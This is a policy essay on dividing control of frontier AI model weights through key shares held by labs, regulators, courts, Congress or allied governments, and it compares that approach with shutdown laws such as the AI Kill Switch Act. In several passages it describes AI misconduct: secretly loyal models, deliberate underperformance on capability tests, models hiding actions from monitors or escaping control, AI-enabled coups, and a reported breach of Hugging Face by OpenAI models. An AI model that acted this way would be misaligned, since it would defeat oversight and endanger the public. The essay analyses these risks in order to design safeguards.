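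Governments have security-cleared staff and intelligence about foreign spies, which would help them protect a key share from theft. These resources are less useful against the lab's own chief executive, and a government can share much of what they offer. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of American security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, describes an arrangement in which the government shares intelligence with AI developers and expands their access to its staff vetting and penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in). A private custodian could receive the same help.

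The power to punish matters more. Mitch and colleagues compared government-enforced security standards for AI developers with a certification scheme run by the industry. They rated the government's standards high for both security and likely compliance. They rated the industry scheme medium-low for both, since companies could refuse to join and the organisers would be tempted to attract them by softening the requirements. The ratings are judgments based on case studies and interviews, and they cover security standards, not keys. The researchers also found that the government option would burden companies most, while an industry scheme could draw on more technical knowledge.

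Even so, the comparison supports public enforcement, which does not require public custody. A law could make labs give a required share to a private custodian and make it a crime for executives to keep a secret copy of the weights. The better reason for a public holder is that an agency is independent of the lab from the outset, whereas a private custodian's independence depends on how well the law or its contract protects it.

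### Whether officials could judge a request

A regulator might not understand what it was approving. Forethought expects that a leading lab could have a large technological advantage over its overseers. If officials asked the lab's own AI systems for help, those systems might have the same loyalty the officials were trying to detect. Mitch and colleagues found that security regimes were less effective and left more gaps when the bodies running them lacked authority, money or expertise.

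How serious this is depends on what the officials have to decide. To prevent exclusive access, they mainly need to know who will use the model, on which machines, with which safeguards and records, and whether the lab's board has agreed. Answering these questions takes care more than deep knowledge of AI. Software could answer some of them, as in the design by Petrie and colleagues in which the processor waits for a signed confirmation.

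It is much harder to tell whether a model is secretly loyal, and here the objection is largely right. A model could deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities, and Petrie and colleagues call designing tests that withstand this a very difficult open problem. They add that a chip cannot detect whether its user has malicious intentions. The regulator would have to rely on specialist auditors and check only that they had done their work. Forethought recommends giving auditors the same AI research tools as the lab's own staff, and building expertise in both the executive and the legislature. If a lab refused to share its tools, a regulator with a required share could at least withhold its consent until the lab did so.

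### Whether the veto would become a formality

Almost every request would be legitimate, so officials would get used to approving them. Suppose, for illustration, that labs send 10,000 requests a year and one is an attempt at abuse. If officials had a 90% chance of catching it and wrongly flagged only 1% of legitimate requests, they would still raise about 100 false alarms a year, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. After that many false alarms, people tend to stop investigating.

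Sending the officials fewer requests would help. If general rules covered routine work and the officials saw only 100 unusual requests a year, including the abusive one, they would raise about one false alarm, and nearly half of all alarms would be real. This works only if an abuser cannot disguise the request as routine, so the officials would have to write the general rules to prevent that.

A veto can also be useful even if no one uses it, because executives who expect a refusal may never ask. A record of no refusals could therefore mean that the veto is working or that officials approve everything. The regulator could find out by testing its own staff. Forethought recommends that labs appoint a team to try to gain unauthorised access to models under realistic conditions. Such a team could occasionally send the regulator an improper request to see whether officials refuse it.

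Officials would still face pressure to approve requests. A delay costs the lab money immediately, and its executives will complain, while an improper approval may have no visible effect for years. Mitch and colleagues report a concern that overly strict security rules could slow innovation and make American companies less competitive, and a lab could make that argument after every refusal.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes licenses for computing power that could renew automatically in normal conditions. The authority would refuse renewal only when the risk was high, for instance if chips had moved to a forbidden country. If a regulator used its key share the same way, its veto would depend on someone warning it that something was wrong. An inspection may reveal a missing chip but probably not an executive's private project, and the most likely source of a warning would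 be an employee. Forethought recommends legal protection for whistleblowers for this reason. In its own scenario, though, AI systems have replaced most of the employees who might speak up. It also suggests designing AI systems to alert outsiders if someone asks for help with a coup, but a system secretly loyal to the coup's leader would not send the alert.

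## The case that a share moves control to the executive branch

A required share can stop a lab's executives because the official holding it can refuse consent for any reason, including that the lab criticised the President or that a rival supported him. Several American critics of government control over AI think the danger of such abuse outweighs the benefit. They were writing about licences, public ownership and the approval of new models, not key shares, but they object mainly to official discretion, and a share would give officials a great deal of it.

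### Objections to official discretion

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the President already controls the release of frontier models. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary testing scheme and said that it created no licensing requirement. Later that month, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Conner thinks OpenAI had noticed that export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two models two weeks earlier. He argues that no president should have sole control over such decisions.

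The administration disputes part of this account. In *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), two unnamed people told CNBC that the White House was choosing which companies could use the newest models, but a White House official said it did not approve private releases. Outsiders cannot check who is right, because the government has not published its rules. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the testing framework, finalised in August, was still unavailable. In mid-October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covered and who had seen it.

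Dean Ball helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and later left the White House. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he considers a licensing agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. He doubts that one body could understand every risk of a general-purpose technology, and expects both the AI industry and its opponents to put political pressure on it. He concludes that licensing is "too deep a concentration of power". He prefers federal testing for national-security risks and private organisations that inspect labs and check their safety claims. A key share would make the technology's breadth a bigger problem, because refusing to decrypt a general model stops every use of it, harmless or dangerous, while refusing to approve a medicine keeps only one product off the market.

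In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours free markets, opposes both outright nationalisation of AI and "soft" versions, such as public stakes in AI companies. Under either, officials would decide which firms to support and which technical solutions to develop, and he thinks competition makes those choices better. A key share brings no ownership or profits, so this argument applies to it only partly, unless officials can consent to one lab's model and refuse a similar one from its competitor. Thierer prefers general regulations that apply to everyone, and a share would come closer to that if officials applied the same published standards to every lab.

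Anton Leicht expects governments to take control of frontier AI whatever critics say, because he thinks the security risks are real. In *Locked Down*, he worries about who will end up with that control. Officials tell labs they want a say in important decisions, and labs agree though no law requires it, partly because they fear something worse and partly because their own products alarm them. Leicht warns that if nobody resists, intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees" may end up controlling frontier AI.

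Some events since June 2026 fit his prediction. Under the June order, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified process to decide which models the testing scheme covers, according to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026). In October, Trump put the director of national intelligence in charge of a new federal Super Intelligence Force, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Neither step proves that civilian agencies are losing control for good, and the NSA is an obvious choice for judging hacking abilities. But a key share would push control toward security agencies, because the agencies best at guarding keys are also the most secretive. A government that chose its key holder for security would probably choose one the public could not watch.

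### Refusing consent to punish or reward

Conner gives two hypothetical examples of favouritism. Before an election, the administration could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model and deny it to the Democratic National Committee. Or the President could hold back a company's model while a competitor in which his family had invested released its own.

An official who holds a required key share can block a company's model by withholding that share. Favouring one political party's committee is harder, because a lab usually serves all its customers from the same machines, and refusing to load the model would shut everyone out. The official could do it by consenting only to software that serves a list of approved users. The conditions that would let a regulator control how executives use a model would also let it choose which customers benefit.

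When the government's share is not required, as in the 2-of-3 arrangement, officials gain less control, but officials alone also cannot stop the lab's executives.

Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a restriction is meant as punishment or caution. The export controls on Anthropic came while the company was fighting the Defense Department in court over a separate blacklisting. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, read the episode as the government making a public example of Anthropic. Yet the Center for American Progress accepts that the controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed similar ones.

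### Trading consent for concessions

Loesel (2026) argues in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that if government approval is all that stands between a lab and its revenue, an administration can delay a model until the lab makes concessions. It might begin by asking for proof that the model will not help build a cyberweapon, and a later administration might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy.

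He bases this prediction on China. In 2022 the Chinese government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms, and in 2023 it extended registration and security assessments to public generative AI services. Regulators then began withholding approval until a model's answers matched what the government calls core socialist values, which turned registration into a licence. The comparison is imperfect, because an American lab could challenge a public demand about speech in an independent court. But the demand might come in private, and a lab that had given in would have little reason to sue. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, considers the risk of retaliation particularly high for products like AI that can create expressive content.

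A lab loses far more from a delay than the officials do. Suppose a new model would earn $20 million a day, and officials can delay its release for 60 days without giving a reason. The lab could lose up to $1.2 billion. If the officials demand something that would cost the lab $300 million, giving in costs a quarter as much as waiting out the full delay, even if the demand has nothing to do with safety.

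The shorter the period officials' consent covers, the more often they can bargain. A five-year licence gives them one opportunity every five years, while consent that expires every month gives them sixty in the same period. A share would need short permissions to stay effective against a lab's executives, but short permissions also make it more useful to an official who wants something from the lab.

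The bargain may also suit the lab. Just Security argues that leading AI companies could welcome a partnership with the White House because the partnership would protect them from competitors. The June order provides for "trusted partners" to receive early access to powerful models but does not define the term. Officials with a share in several labs' keys could reward a cooperative lab by delaying its rivals, and that lab would have no reason to complain. The cooperative lab's veto would not prevent this, because the lab would be using it in agreement with the government.

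### Using the model without the lab

To run a model, officials need a copy of the encrypted weights, enough key shares to decrypt them and suitable computers, so a required share alone does not let them do it. Three agencies under one superior could supply the shares in the 3-of-5 arrangement, as could the regulator and a custodian it had pressured in the 2-of-3 arrangement. A 2-of-2 key prevents this unless the government can force the lab to hand over its share.

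Forethought explains why a government might want this power. Its analysis of AI-enabled coups, which also supports the case against lab leaders, names heads of state among the most likely plotters. In one scenario, a head of state moves all frontier AI development into a new agency, citing national security, and keeps the best system for himself. The system helps his party win elections by large margins and helps him prosecute selected opponents. He then uses it to attack the country's infrastructure, blames a foreign power, claims emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature. In another scenario, a president uses exclusive hacking abilities to take over the army's robots after the legislature opposes him.

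The second scenario assumes that robots have replaced many soldiers. Both scenarios require the leader to be able to use the model, which a veto does not allow. A president who could only refuse consent could hurt a lab but could not use its model to make plans.

A government that held only one required share could still gain exclusive access in two ways. Officials could demand a working copy, or a second key share, in exchange for their consent. They could also use a copy they already had. The June order gives the government access to covered models 30 days before the labs' other partners. If that access ever meant running a model on government machines, officials could keep it running there and refuse consent for every other machine. They would need the lab's agreement only once, when the weights were first loaded. To prevent this, the lab would need its own required share, and its consent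 to government use would have to expire.

Democratic governments would also have fewer internal checks if AI systems did the work of officials. A post from the Institute for Law & AI argues that such systems could apply a president's preferences directly throughout the executive branch, making complete central control technically possible for the first time. A separate commentary from the institute calls it unwise to rely on the executive's good faith to govern its own AI systems, and proposes that Congress approve those systems before use.

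### How a withheld share differs from a refused licence

An agency that wants to stop a licensed company normally has to revoke its licence. If key permissions expire by default, a lab loses access to its model unless an official acts, so the holder of a required share can stop the lab by doing nothing.

Officials could also easily disguise inaction by leaving a request in a queue or saying that they were rechecking the signed record of the enclave's software. The lab would not know whether it was being punished or waiting for an overworked engineer, and journalists and legislators would have even less information.

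Courts normally review decisions, and Anthropic could sue over its blacklisting because the Defense Department had made one. American courts can also order an agency to act after an unreasonable delay, but a lab would first have to show that the delay was unreasonable, and officials might defend it with technical or classified reasons. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal framework for restricting dangerous AI, holds that an agency's authority must come from Congress and that requiring approval for models may raise questions of due process, the right to fair procedures. A lab would find it hard to demand fair procedures if officials had not announced a decision.

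A company that disagrees with an order can usually keep operating while it argues its case, and risk the penalty. If the regulator withholds its share, the company cannot do this because the model will not load. A judge could suspend the revocation of a licence immediately, but cannot decrypt the weights, and would have to order the official to contribute the share and then punish any refusal, which takes time. If a new model stays ahead of its rivals for only a few months, a lab that wins its case after a year has gained very little.

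The contrast is weaker in an emergency. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department can already impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, with no public consultation. The company may have to comply before any hearing, but it does receive a letter, which it can describe to the public and challenge in court.

### The reply from the other side

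Supporters of a share can answer that the state already has coercive power over labs, and that refusing to create a key share would leave that power in place. The June letter was enough to make Anthropic withdraw two models from every customer within hours. According to the newsletter Nonzero, Anthropic and OpenAI both went along with the President's decisions despite little explanation and an unclear legal basis.

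Written rules governing a share might bind officials as well as labs. Rozenshtein argues that if Washington intends to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should set meaningful standards and a defined process. He notes that days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had similarly proposed that the government be able to block a dangerous model, with protection against political favouritism.

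The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* suggests one such protection. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, would review models, and the department's export-control bureau could restrict a model only on the basis of a written CAISI finding. Congress would set the standard of evidence for emergencies. A law could similarly let officials who hold a key share refuse consent only if they give a written finding.

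Software could reduce some of the secrecy by recording when each request arrived and when officials answered, which would give courts and legislators a dated record of any delay. It could also count silence as consent after, say, ten days, but this would weaken the check on lab leaders, because a lab executive who controlled the chips could block the officials' refusal and wait for the deadline to pass.

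Not all the critics would accept this answer. Conner supports a temporary executive power to restrict a model if the government must disclose its use, courts can review it and Congress can override it. He objects to secret control by one person, and a carefully written law could address much of that objection. Ball objects to concentrating so much power over a general technology in a licensing body, and better procedures would not remove that concentration.

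Officials might also have a practical reason to follow the rules. War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, argues that each unpredictable interruption to American models pushes customers towards cheaper Chinese ones, and that the United States needs a mandatory review body, which the June order avoided creating. But export losses build up slowly, and an official who wants to punish a company before an election may not care about them.

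Much depends on whether the share would replace the government's existing powers or add to them. If Congress created a share with strict rules but left export controls and private requests as they were, an official could avoid the rules by using those tools instead. The share would then give the executive branch more power without binding it. If the law made the share the only way to stop a frontier model, the rules would matter much more, but officials could not act against a model outside the key scheme, for example if a lab had secretly kept a readable copy.

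### Evidence that would decide between them

One test of this case is whether officials treat similar models alike. According to Rozenshtein, when the government restricted Anthropic's models, it reportedly had no plans to restrict others with comparable hacking abilities. That would support the critics, unless Anthropic's safeguards were weaker than its competitors', which the two sides disputed. Settling the question would require the test results and the standard officials applied, and the government has not published its framework.

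Counting refusals would not be enough to show favouritism, because there are too few labs and major models. Suppose two labs make ten requests each, and officials refuse one from the first lab and three from the second. If the four refusals fell at random among the twenty requests, the second lab would still receive three or more of them about 29% of the time. Investigators would need the reasons for each refusal to tell bias from chance.

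The conditions attached to approvals would reveal more about the bargaining than refusals would, since a lab that accepts the officials' terms gets their consent. Conditions limited to published risks such as cyberattacks would support the case for a share, while conditions that extended to political answers, government contracts or the treatment of competitors would support Loesel's prediction.

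Written rules, including a legal right to challenge improper demands, protect a lab only if it is willing to enforce them, and Leicht expects labs to accept a good deal of government control to stay in the race. The supporters' case would be much stronger if labs sued, won and got their models back while the models were still worth running.

A trial could provide some of this evidence. For a year, a regulator could hold a required key share for an older model, with every request, delay and condition published afterwards. That would show whether officials met their deadlines and kept to their stated grounds. It would show much less about how they would behave when a president wanted to punish a particular lab, because an older model would probably matter too little for a president to intervene.

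## The case for dividing the public share among branches or countries

The critics' objections would be somewhat weaker if no single official could direct the public share. Several countries, or several branches of one government, could each hold part of it, so that a president who wanted to misuse the share would need help from people he could not dismiss.

### A key shared by nine countries

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, describes the international version in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. He would have a group of democracies build it together and ban frontier training outside the project. He models the project on Intelsat, which governments set up in the 1960s to run a shared network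 of communications satellites.

The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of advanced chips. They would hire one or more existing labs to develop the models, and half of the data centres would be in the United States. The project would encrypt the weights and distribute parts to the founders, who could decrypt them only if two-thirds (six of the nine) agreed. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the plan, suggests Shamir's method for this. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches for the data centres.

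Both measures guard against the United States seizing the data centres once AGI exists. An American regulator could not offer this protection, because the President might order the seizure.

MacAskill proposes the encryption only if it is technically feasible, and he has become more hesitant about an international project since he first wrote the note. He now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up AI research only modestly, and that ordinary commercial pressure will be enough to make AI systems behave as intended.

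### What a founder can block, release or delay

Votes in the project depend on investment. The United States would have 52%, so it could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The other eight founders would together have 15% of the votes. If all eight sided with the United States, they would have 67% in total, just over the two-thirds of votes required.

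The key shares follow a different rule, because each founder counts equally. Applying the block and release tests to both rules gives different answers for the same countries:

| Who acts | Major votes | Key shares, six of nine needed | Kill switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | Can block | Can neither block nor release | Can shut down |
| One other founder alone | Can neither block nor carry | Can neither block nor release | Can shut down |
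| Any four founders other than the United States | Can block | Can block | Can shut down |
| All eight founders other than the United States | Can block but not carry | Can block and release | Can shut down |

The arrangement in the last row would worry an American president. The United States has a veto when the founders vote, but its allies could ignore the vote, combine six of their own shares and decrypt any copy of the weights in their own data centres. The project could prevent this by requiring the American share and any five of the other eight. Four allies could still block decryption, and the United States would probably insist on the change.

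A president who wanted the weights for himself would need shares from five other governments. If Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand all agreed, he would have five shares and need one more. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could then stop him only if all four refused.

The key shares also protect the allies from weaknesses in the voting rules. Companies could buy into the project but would have no votes. MacAskill's figure of 52% for the United States assumes that all the investment counts. If the treaty counted only what countries held, and companies bought all of the 23% offered to new members, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%, and could pass a major decision alone. The main proposal would still require two-thirds of the founders to agree, but the attached draft treaty omits that condition, so under its wording only the key shares would then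 stop the United States from acting alone.

A kill switch lets a single founder delay the project. New Zealand could shut down the data centres, but if six others wanted to continue, they could restart the machines or load the model elsewhere. MacAskill suspects that the United States would reject these switches. He proposes instead that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy them. If the eight allies owned half the chips in equal parts, one of them could remove about 6% of the project's computing power, which would signal its objection but probably not stop the project.

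Dividing the share does not limit what happens between decryptions. Once six founders have agreed to load a model in an American data centre, the United States can make ordinary decisions about its use until the permission expires. New models are also exposed during training, since half the machines would be in the United States. The allies would need sealed training hardware and permissions that expire quickly, as a domestic regulator would.

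### The risks of a single project

The plan would also create a centralised project, which Forethought warned against in its 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. Without competitors, there would be no comparable AI systems to monitor the project's systems for secret loyalties, and the project would have less reason to share its best models. The government and the army would depend on one supplier, so a single hidden flaw would affect both. Forethought advised against centralising development unless other risks made it necessary, and in that case wanted legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee it.

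But the custody rule does not depend on the monopoly. Nine governments could hold shares in the weights of several competing labs, and outsiders with comparable models could still check each lab's systems. The allies would lose the slower pace of a shared project, which is one of MacAskill's main reasons for wanting such a project.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, starts with a project run by the American government alone. Congress would create a board of civilian technical experts, and a supermajority of them would have to approve each major step, such as starting a large training run or letting staff use the finished model. One precedent for how to appoint them is the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities. The President nominates its members and the Senate confirms them. It has up to five members, and no more than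 three can come from one party.

Each member of such a board could hold one key share. If any three shares were enough to decrypt the weights, three members of the same party could act together. If decryption required four, they would need someone from outside their party, and any two members could block it. Dividing shares this way would be simpler than involving a court or another country, but it would offer little protection if the President could dismiss members who refused. Hastings-Woodhouse would also limit the board to technical safety and leaves concentration of power outside the paper's scope. A board with that remit might approve a technically safe model for a president who planned to misuse it.

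### Why Congress cannot simply hold a share

Congress is the obvious holder outside the executive branch, since no president can dismiss its members. The main obstacle is the U.S. Supreme Court's *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge suspended his deportation under a law that gave this power to the Attorney General but let either house of Congress reverse the decision. In December 1975 the House of Representatives did so for Chadha and five others, without debate or a recorded vote, on a resolution that members had not seen in print.

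The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Chadha. The majority reasoned that the House had changed the legal rights of people outside Congress, which Congress can do only by passing a law through both houses and presenting it to the President. If Congress told an agency to decide requests to decrypt a model but kept a key share for itself, a house that withheld its share would be overruling the agency in much the same way.

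Congress had often reserved such powers before. In his dissent, Justice Byron White listed 55 statutes with vetoes of this kind, covering arms sales and exports of defence technology and nuclear materials. He argued that modern government needs more flexibility to keep its branches in balance. The majority accepted that the veto was convenient but held that this did not make it constitutional.

Congress could still keep some decisions for itself. For example, it could forbid labs from giving a model's weights to a foreign government unless a new law allowed that particular transfer. Either house could block the transfer by not passing the law. *Chadha* would probably not prevent this, because Congress would not have delegated the decision to an agency. But passing a law takes too long for anything except rare, major transfers.

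An official who works for Congress could not hold the share on its behalf either, under the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). A 1985 deficit law gave the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's auditing office, the final say over which spending the President had to cut. Congress could remove the Comptroller General for reasons as broad as inefficiency. The Court held that Congress may not give the power to carry out a law to an official it can remove, because that official has reason to obey Congress even if Congress never removes anyone.

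The Court rejected the argument by the law's defenders that the Comptroller General's task was mechanical, because applying the statute required him to interpret it and judge facts. An official who decides whether a decryption request meets a law's conditions would do the same. A computer at the auditing office that contributed its share whenever the paperwork was complete might survive a legal challenge, but it would give Congress a record of each decryption without any power to stop one.

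These rulings limit Forethought's suggestion that a legislature approve a project's most dangerous decisions and the removal of its top officials. In the United States, Congress can remove executive officials only by impeachment, and it can approve individual decisions only by passing laws. But the Senate confirms senior appointments, so it could help choose who holds the shares, and it would have to approve a treaty that gave shares to allies. Congress can also demand information. The law in *Chadha* required officials to report each suspended deportation with their reasons, and the Court left that requirement in place when it struck down the veto.

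### Courts and states

Federal judges keep their posts whoever is President, and they already rule on requests from officials. To get a warrant to search a house, a police officer gives a judge sworn evidence, and the judge decides whether it meets the legal standard. A judge could likewise decide whether a request to move a model's weights met the conditions that Congress had set. The coup report similarly suggests letting a court veto unlawful orders to large groups of autonomous weapons.

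The conditions would have to be specific. If the law left judges to decide whether a move was wise, they would be making a policy decision without the training for it, and opponents could argue that they were doing the executive branch's work.

A state government could also hold a share, since governors do not answer to the President. Congress can override state law but cannot order state officials to run a federal programme, so a state could hold a share securely only if both Congress and the state agreed. A governor might have local reasons to approve whatever a large employer wanted, or to withhold approval to get a new data centre.

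### A share that needs a judge's order

Congress could require a judge's order by dividing the public share between an agency and a court. Suppose again that the secret is 7 and all arithmetic is modulo 17. The lab holds 3, the agency 9 and the court 12. These add up to 24, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 17. Two holders who combine their numbers learn nothing about the secret. Any of the three can block its recovery, so each would need backups, as with a 2-of-2 key.

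Congress would hold no key share, but the enclave would combine the three shares only after receiving a signed receipt showing that notice had reached the intelligence committees of both houses, which include members of both parties. A computer would have to issue the receipt automatically, because a committee chair who could withhold it would have the kind of veto that *Chadha* forbids.

Suppose a lab wants to run its newest model in a second data centre, in another state:

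1. The lab sends the agency the model's fingerprint, a list of the machines that will receive the weights, the software they will run and the period it wants, say 90 days. It can ship the encrypted weights at any time.
2. The agency has ten days to inspect the site and check the machines' signed records. If it is satisfied, it applies to the court with a sworn statement and sends notice to the committees.
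3. The judge checks the application against the conditions in the law. By this point the lab and the agency both want the move, so the court appoints a lawyer to argue against it, as the secret court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance can already do.
4. The judge signs an order that names the weights, the machines and the end date. The lab, the agency and the court send their numbers to the new enclave, which decrypts the weights and erases the key.
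5. After 90 days the permission lapses, and the lab has to apply again.

If the President told the agency to get a copy of the weights for his own use, the agency would need the lab's key share. If the lab gave in, the agency would still have to describe the machines and the purpose to a judge, and the committees would hear of it before anyone could read the weights. Officials could lie about the purpose, and a judge who knew little about AI might believe them. But lying in a sworn statement is a crime, and the committees could compare the statement with what happened later.

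Under this design, an agency could still block a lab by ignoring its request, because the judge could not supply the agency's number. Congress could give the court a sealed copy of that number to open if the agency missed its deadline. The lab and the court could then release the weights without the agency, but a thief would have to steal from only two holders instead of three. Whether to include the copy depends on whether Congress worries more that an agency will obstruct a lab or that a judge will make a mistake.

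### Slower decisions

Ten days at the agency and a few more in court would delay a lab by about two weeks, which matters if its lead lasts only a few months. The majority in *Chadha* faced a similar complaint about the burden of lawmaking and replied that the Framers had accepted delay to prevent arbitrary power. That defends slow procedures in general, but a lab competing with foreign rivals would want a more practical answer.

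Only some decisions need to be slow. A judge could approve routine restarts in advance, leaving the full procedure for new models and new sites. Stopping could be faster still. In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, the President or any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once. If the staff's concern was hard to settle, the board would decide whether to resume.

Dividing the share among more holders need not cause delay if a request can proceed without some of them. Suppose each of nine governments has a 90% chance of answering a request within a day, independently of the others. All nine would answer in time only 39% of the time, but at least six would do so more than 99% of the time. With the same odds, a single regulator would answer in time 90% of the time, and an agency and a court that both had to answer would do so 81% of the time. These figures measure only how quickly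 governments reply, and six prompt replies may include several refusals.

### More places to attack

MacAskill accepts that involving more countries could make security harder. But theft of the key is not the main problem. Suppose each founder had a 20% chance each year of losing its share to a thief, four times the risk assumed earlier for a regulator. If the thefts were independent, a thief would have about a 0.3% chance of collecting six shares in a given year, though connected intelligence networks would raise that chance.

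The data centres are a bigger concern because the weights are readable there while a model runs. If nine sites each had a 2% yearly chance of a breach that exposed the running model, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be about 17%. The founders could reduce that risk by running their strongest models at one or two sites, since they can hold key shares without hosting any machines. But the countries hosting those sites would then physically control the machines, which is the danger that spreading them out was meant to reduce.

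### Allies' own interests

Allies might use their shares to bargain. For instance, four founders could refuse to decrypt a model until the United States relaxed its rules on selling chip equipment to China or gave their companies cheaper access. This would be harder than for a single American official, because four governments would have to agree on what to demand. But it would still give foreign governments a say over work that American companies do in the United States.

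MacAskill sees the allies' self-interest as a protection, because each country fears that another will gain control of AGI and so will insist on checks. He also argues that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want this than one picked at random. The argument is weaker if the other leaders depend on the United States for their defence and would rather go along with it than oppose it.

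The American government would also have to be willing to join. MacAskill thinks that shared costs, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips could attract it, and that allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines. He admits that these countries are far from making such threats today, but thinks the threats would become more plausible if leaders believed AGI was close. By then the United States might already have a model it did not want to share.

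Congress could divide the public share among branches of the American government without foreign agreement, and sooner than countries could agree to divide it among themselves. This division would also be useful within an international scheme, because MacAskill gives the United States one share but does not say who would control it. The President probably would, unless Congress required a judge's order.

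## The case for shutdown orders and audits instead of keys

Aviation officials can ground an airliner without holding anything the airline needs to start it. Many people who want the state to be able to stop a dangerous AI model would treat labs the same way. A law would require labs to be able to switch their models off, let officials order a shutdown, and punish those that refuse. The government would hold no key share, so it could not lose one, and labs would not need special hardware.

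### The AI Kill Switch Act

The bill closest to this idea is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office also pointed to the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June, for which the government had "awkwardly" relied on an export law.

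The bill covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, the company running it offers it to outsiders, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test exempts a lab's newest model, which is usually its most capable, because that model earned nothing the year before. The Secretary of Homeland Security could close this gap in the yearly update to the definitions that the bill requires.

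A covered company would have to keep the technical ability to stop the system from answering requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down completely. When writing the rules, the department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

The Secretary could order any of the required steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Neither could veto the order, and all three officials answer to the President. The Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred, which means one of the following:

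- someone or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system did something its developer or operator did not intend, and killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage
- the system hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system escaped control, for instance by pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

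Rep. Ted Lieu's bill does not count incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover the event that prompted it.

It also doesn't cover most of what worries people about lab leaders. Nearly all the triggers concern a system that disobeys the company. If a chief executive used an obedient model to plan a seizure of power, the model would be doing what its operator intended, so the Secretary would have no covered incident to act on. A secretly loyal model that deceived the lab's monitors might count as one, but someone would have to discover the deception first.

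The company would carry out the order itself. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, officials would get no switch and no direct access to the company's servers. The company would have to preserve the weights and operating records, warn users and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check compliance, by inspection if necessary, and report its reasons to Congress.

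A company that objected would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order would stay in force in the meantime, and the request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill sets no end date for an order.

After notice and a hearing, a company could face fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The Attorney General could also sue. For a company whose system earns $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, the larger fine would be ruinous. A company whose system earned $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day, could pay it and keep almost two-thirds of its revenue. The fines apply to companies, not to the executives who decide to disobey.

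In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-ranking post, wanted a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January. Otherwise he would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. In December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that lawmakers had no clear consensus on what a final AI law should include.

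Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who also opposes public ownership of AI companies, said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that officials were very unlikely to be able to use such a power immediately against a cyberattack, and that misuse was more likely. He also expected companies to meet only the government's minimum standard instead of competing on safety.

### Blocking a model before release

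A shutdown order comes after something has gone wrong. Other proposals would let the government act earlier, when a lab wants to release a model.

Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified outside body would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. If the tests showed unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. Amodei would limit this power to those four dangers and add protections against political favouritism, because he thinks neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI.

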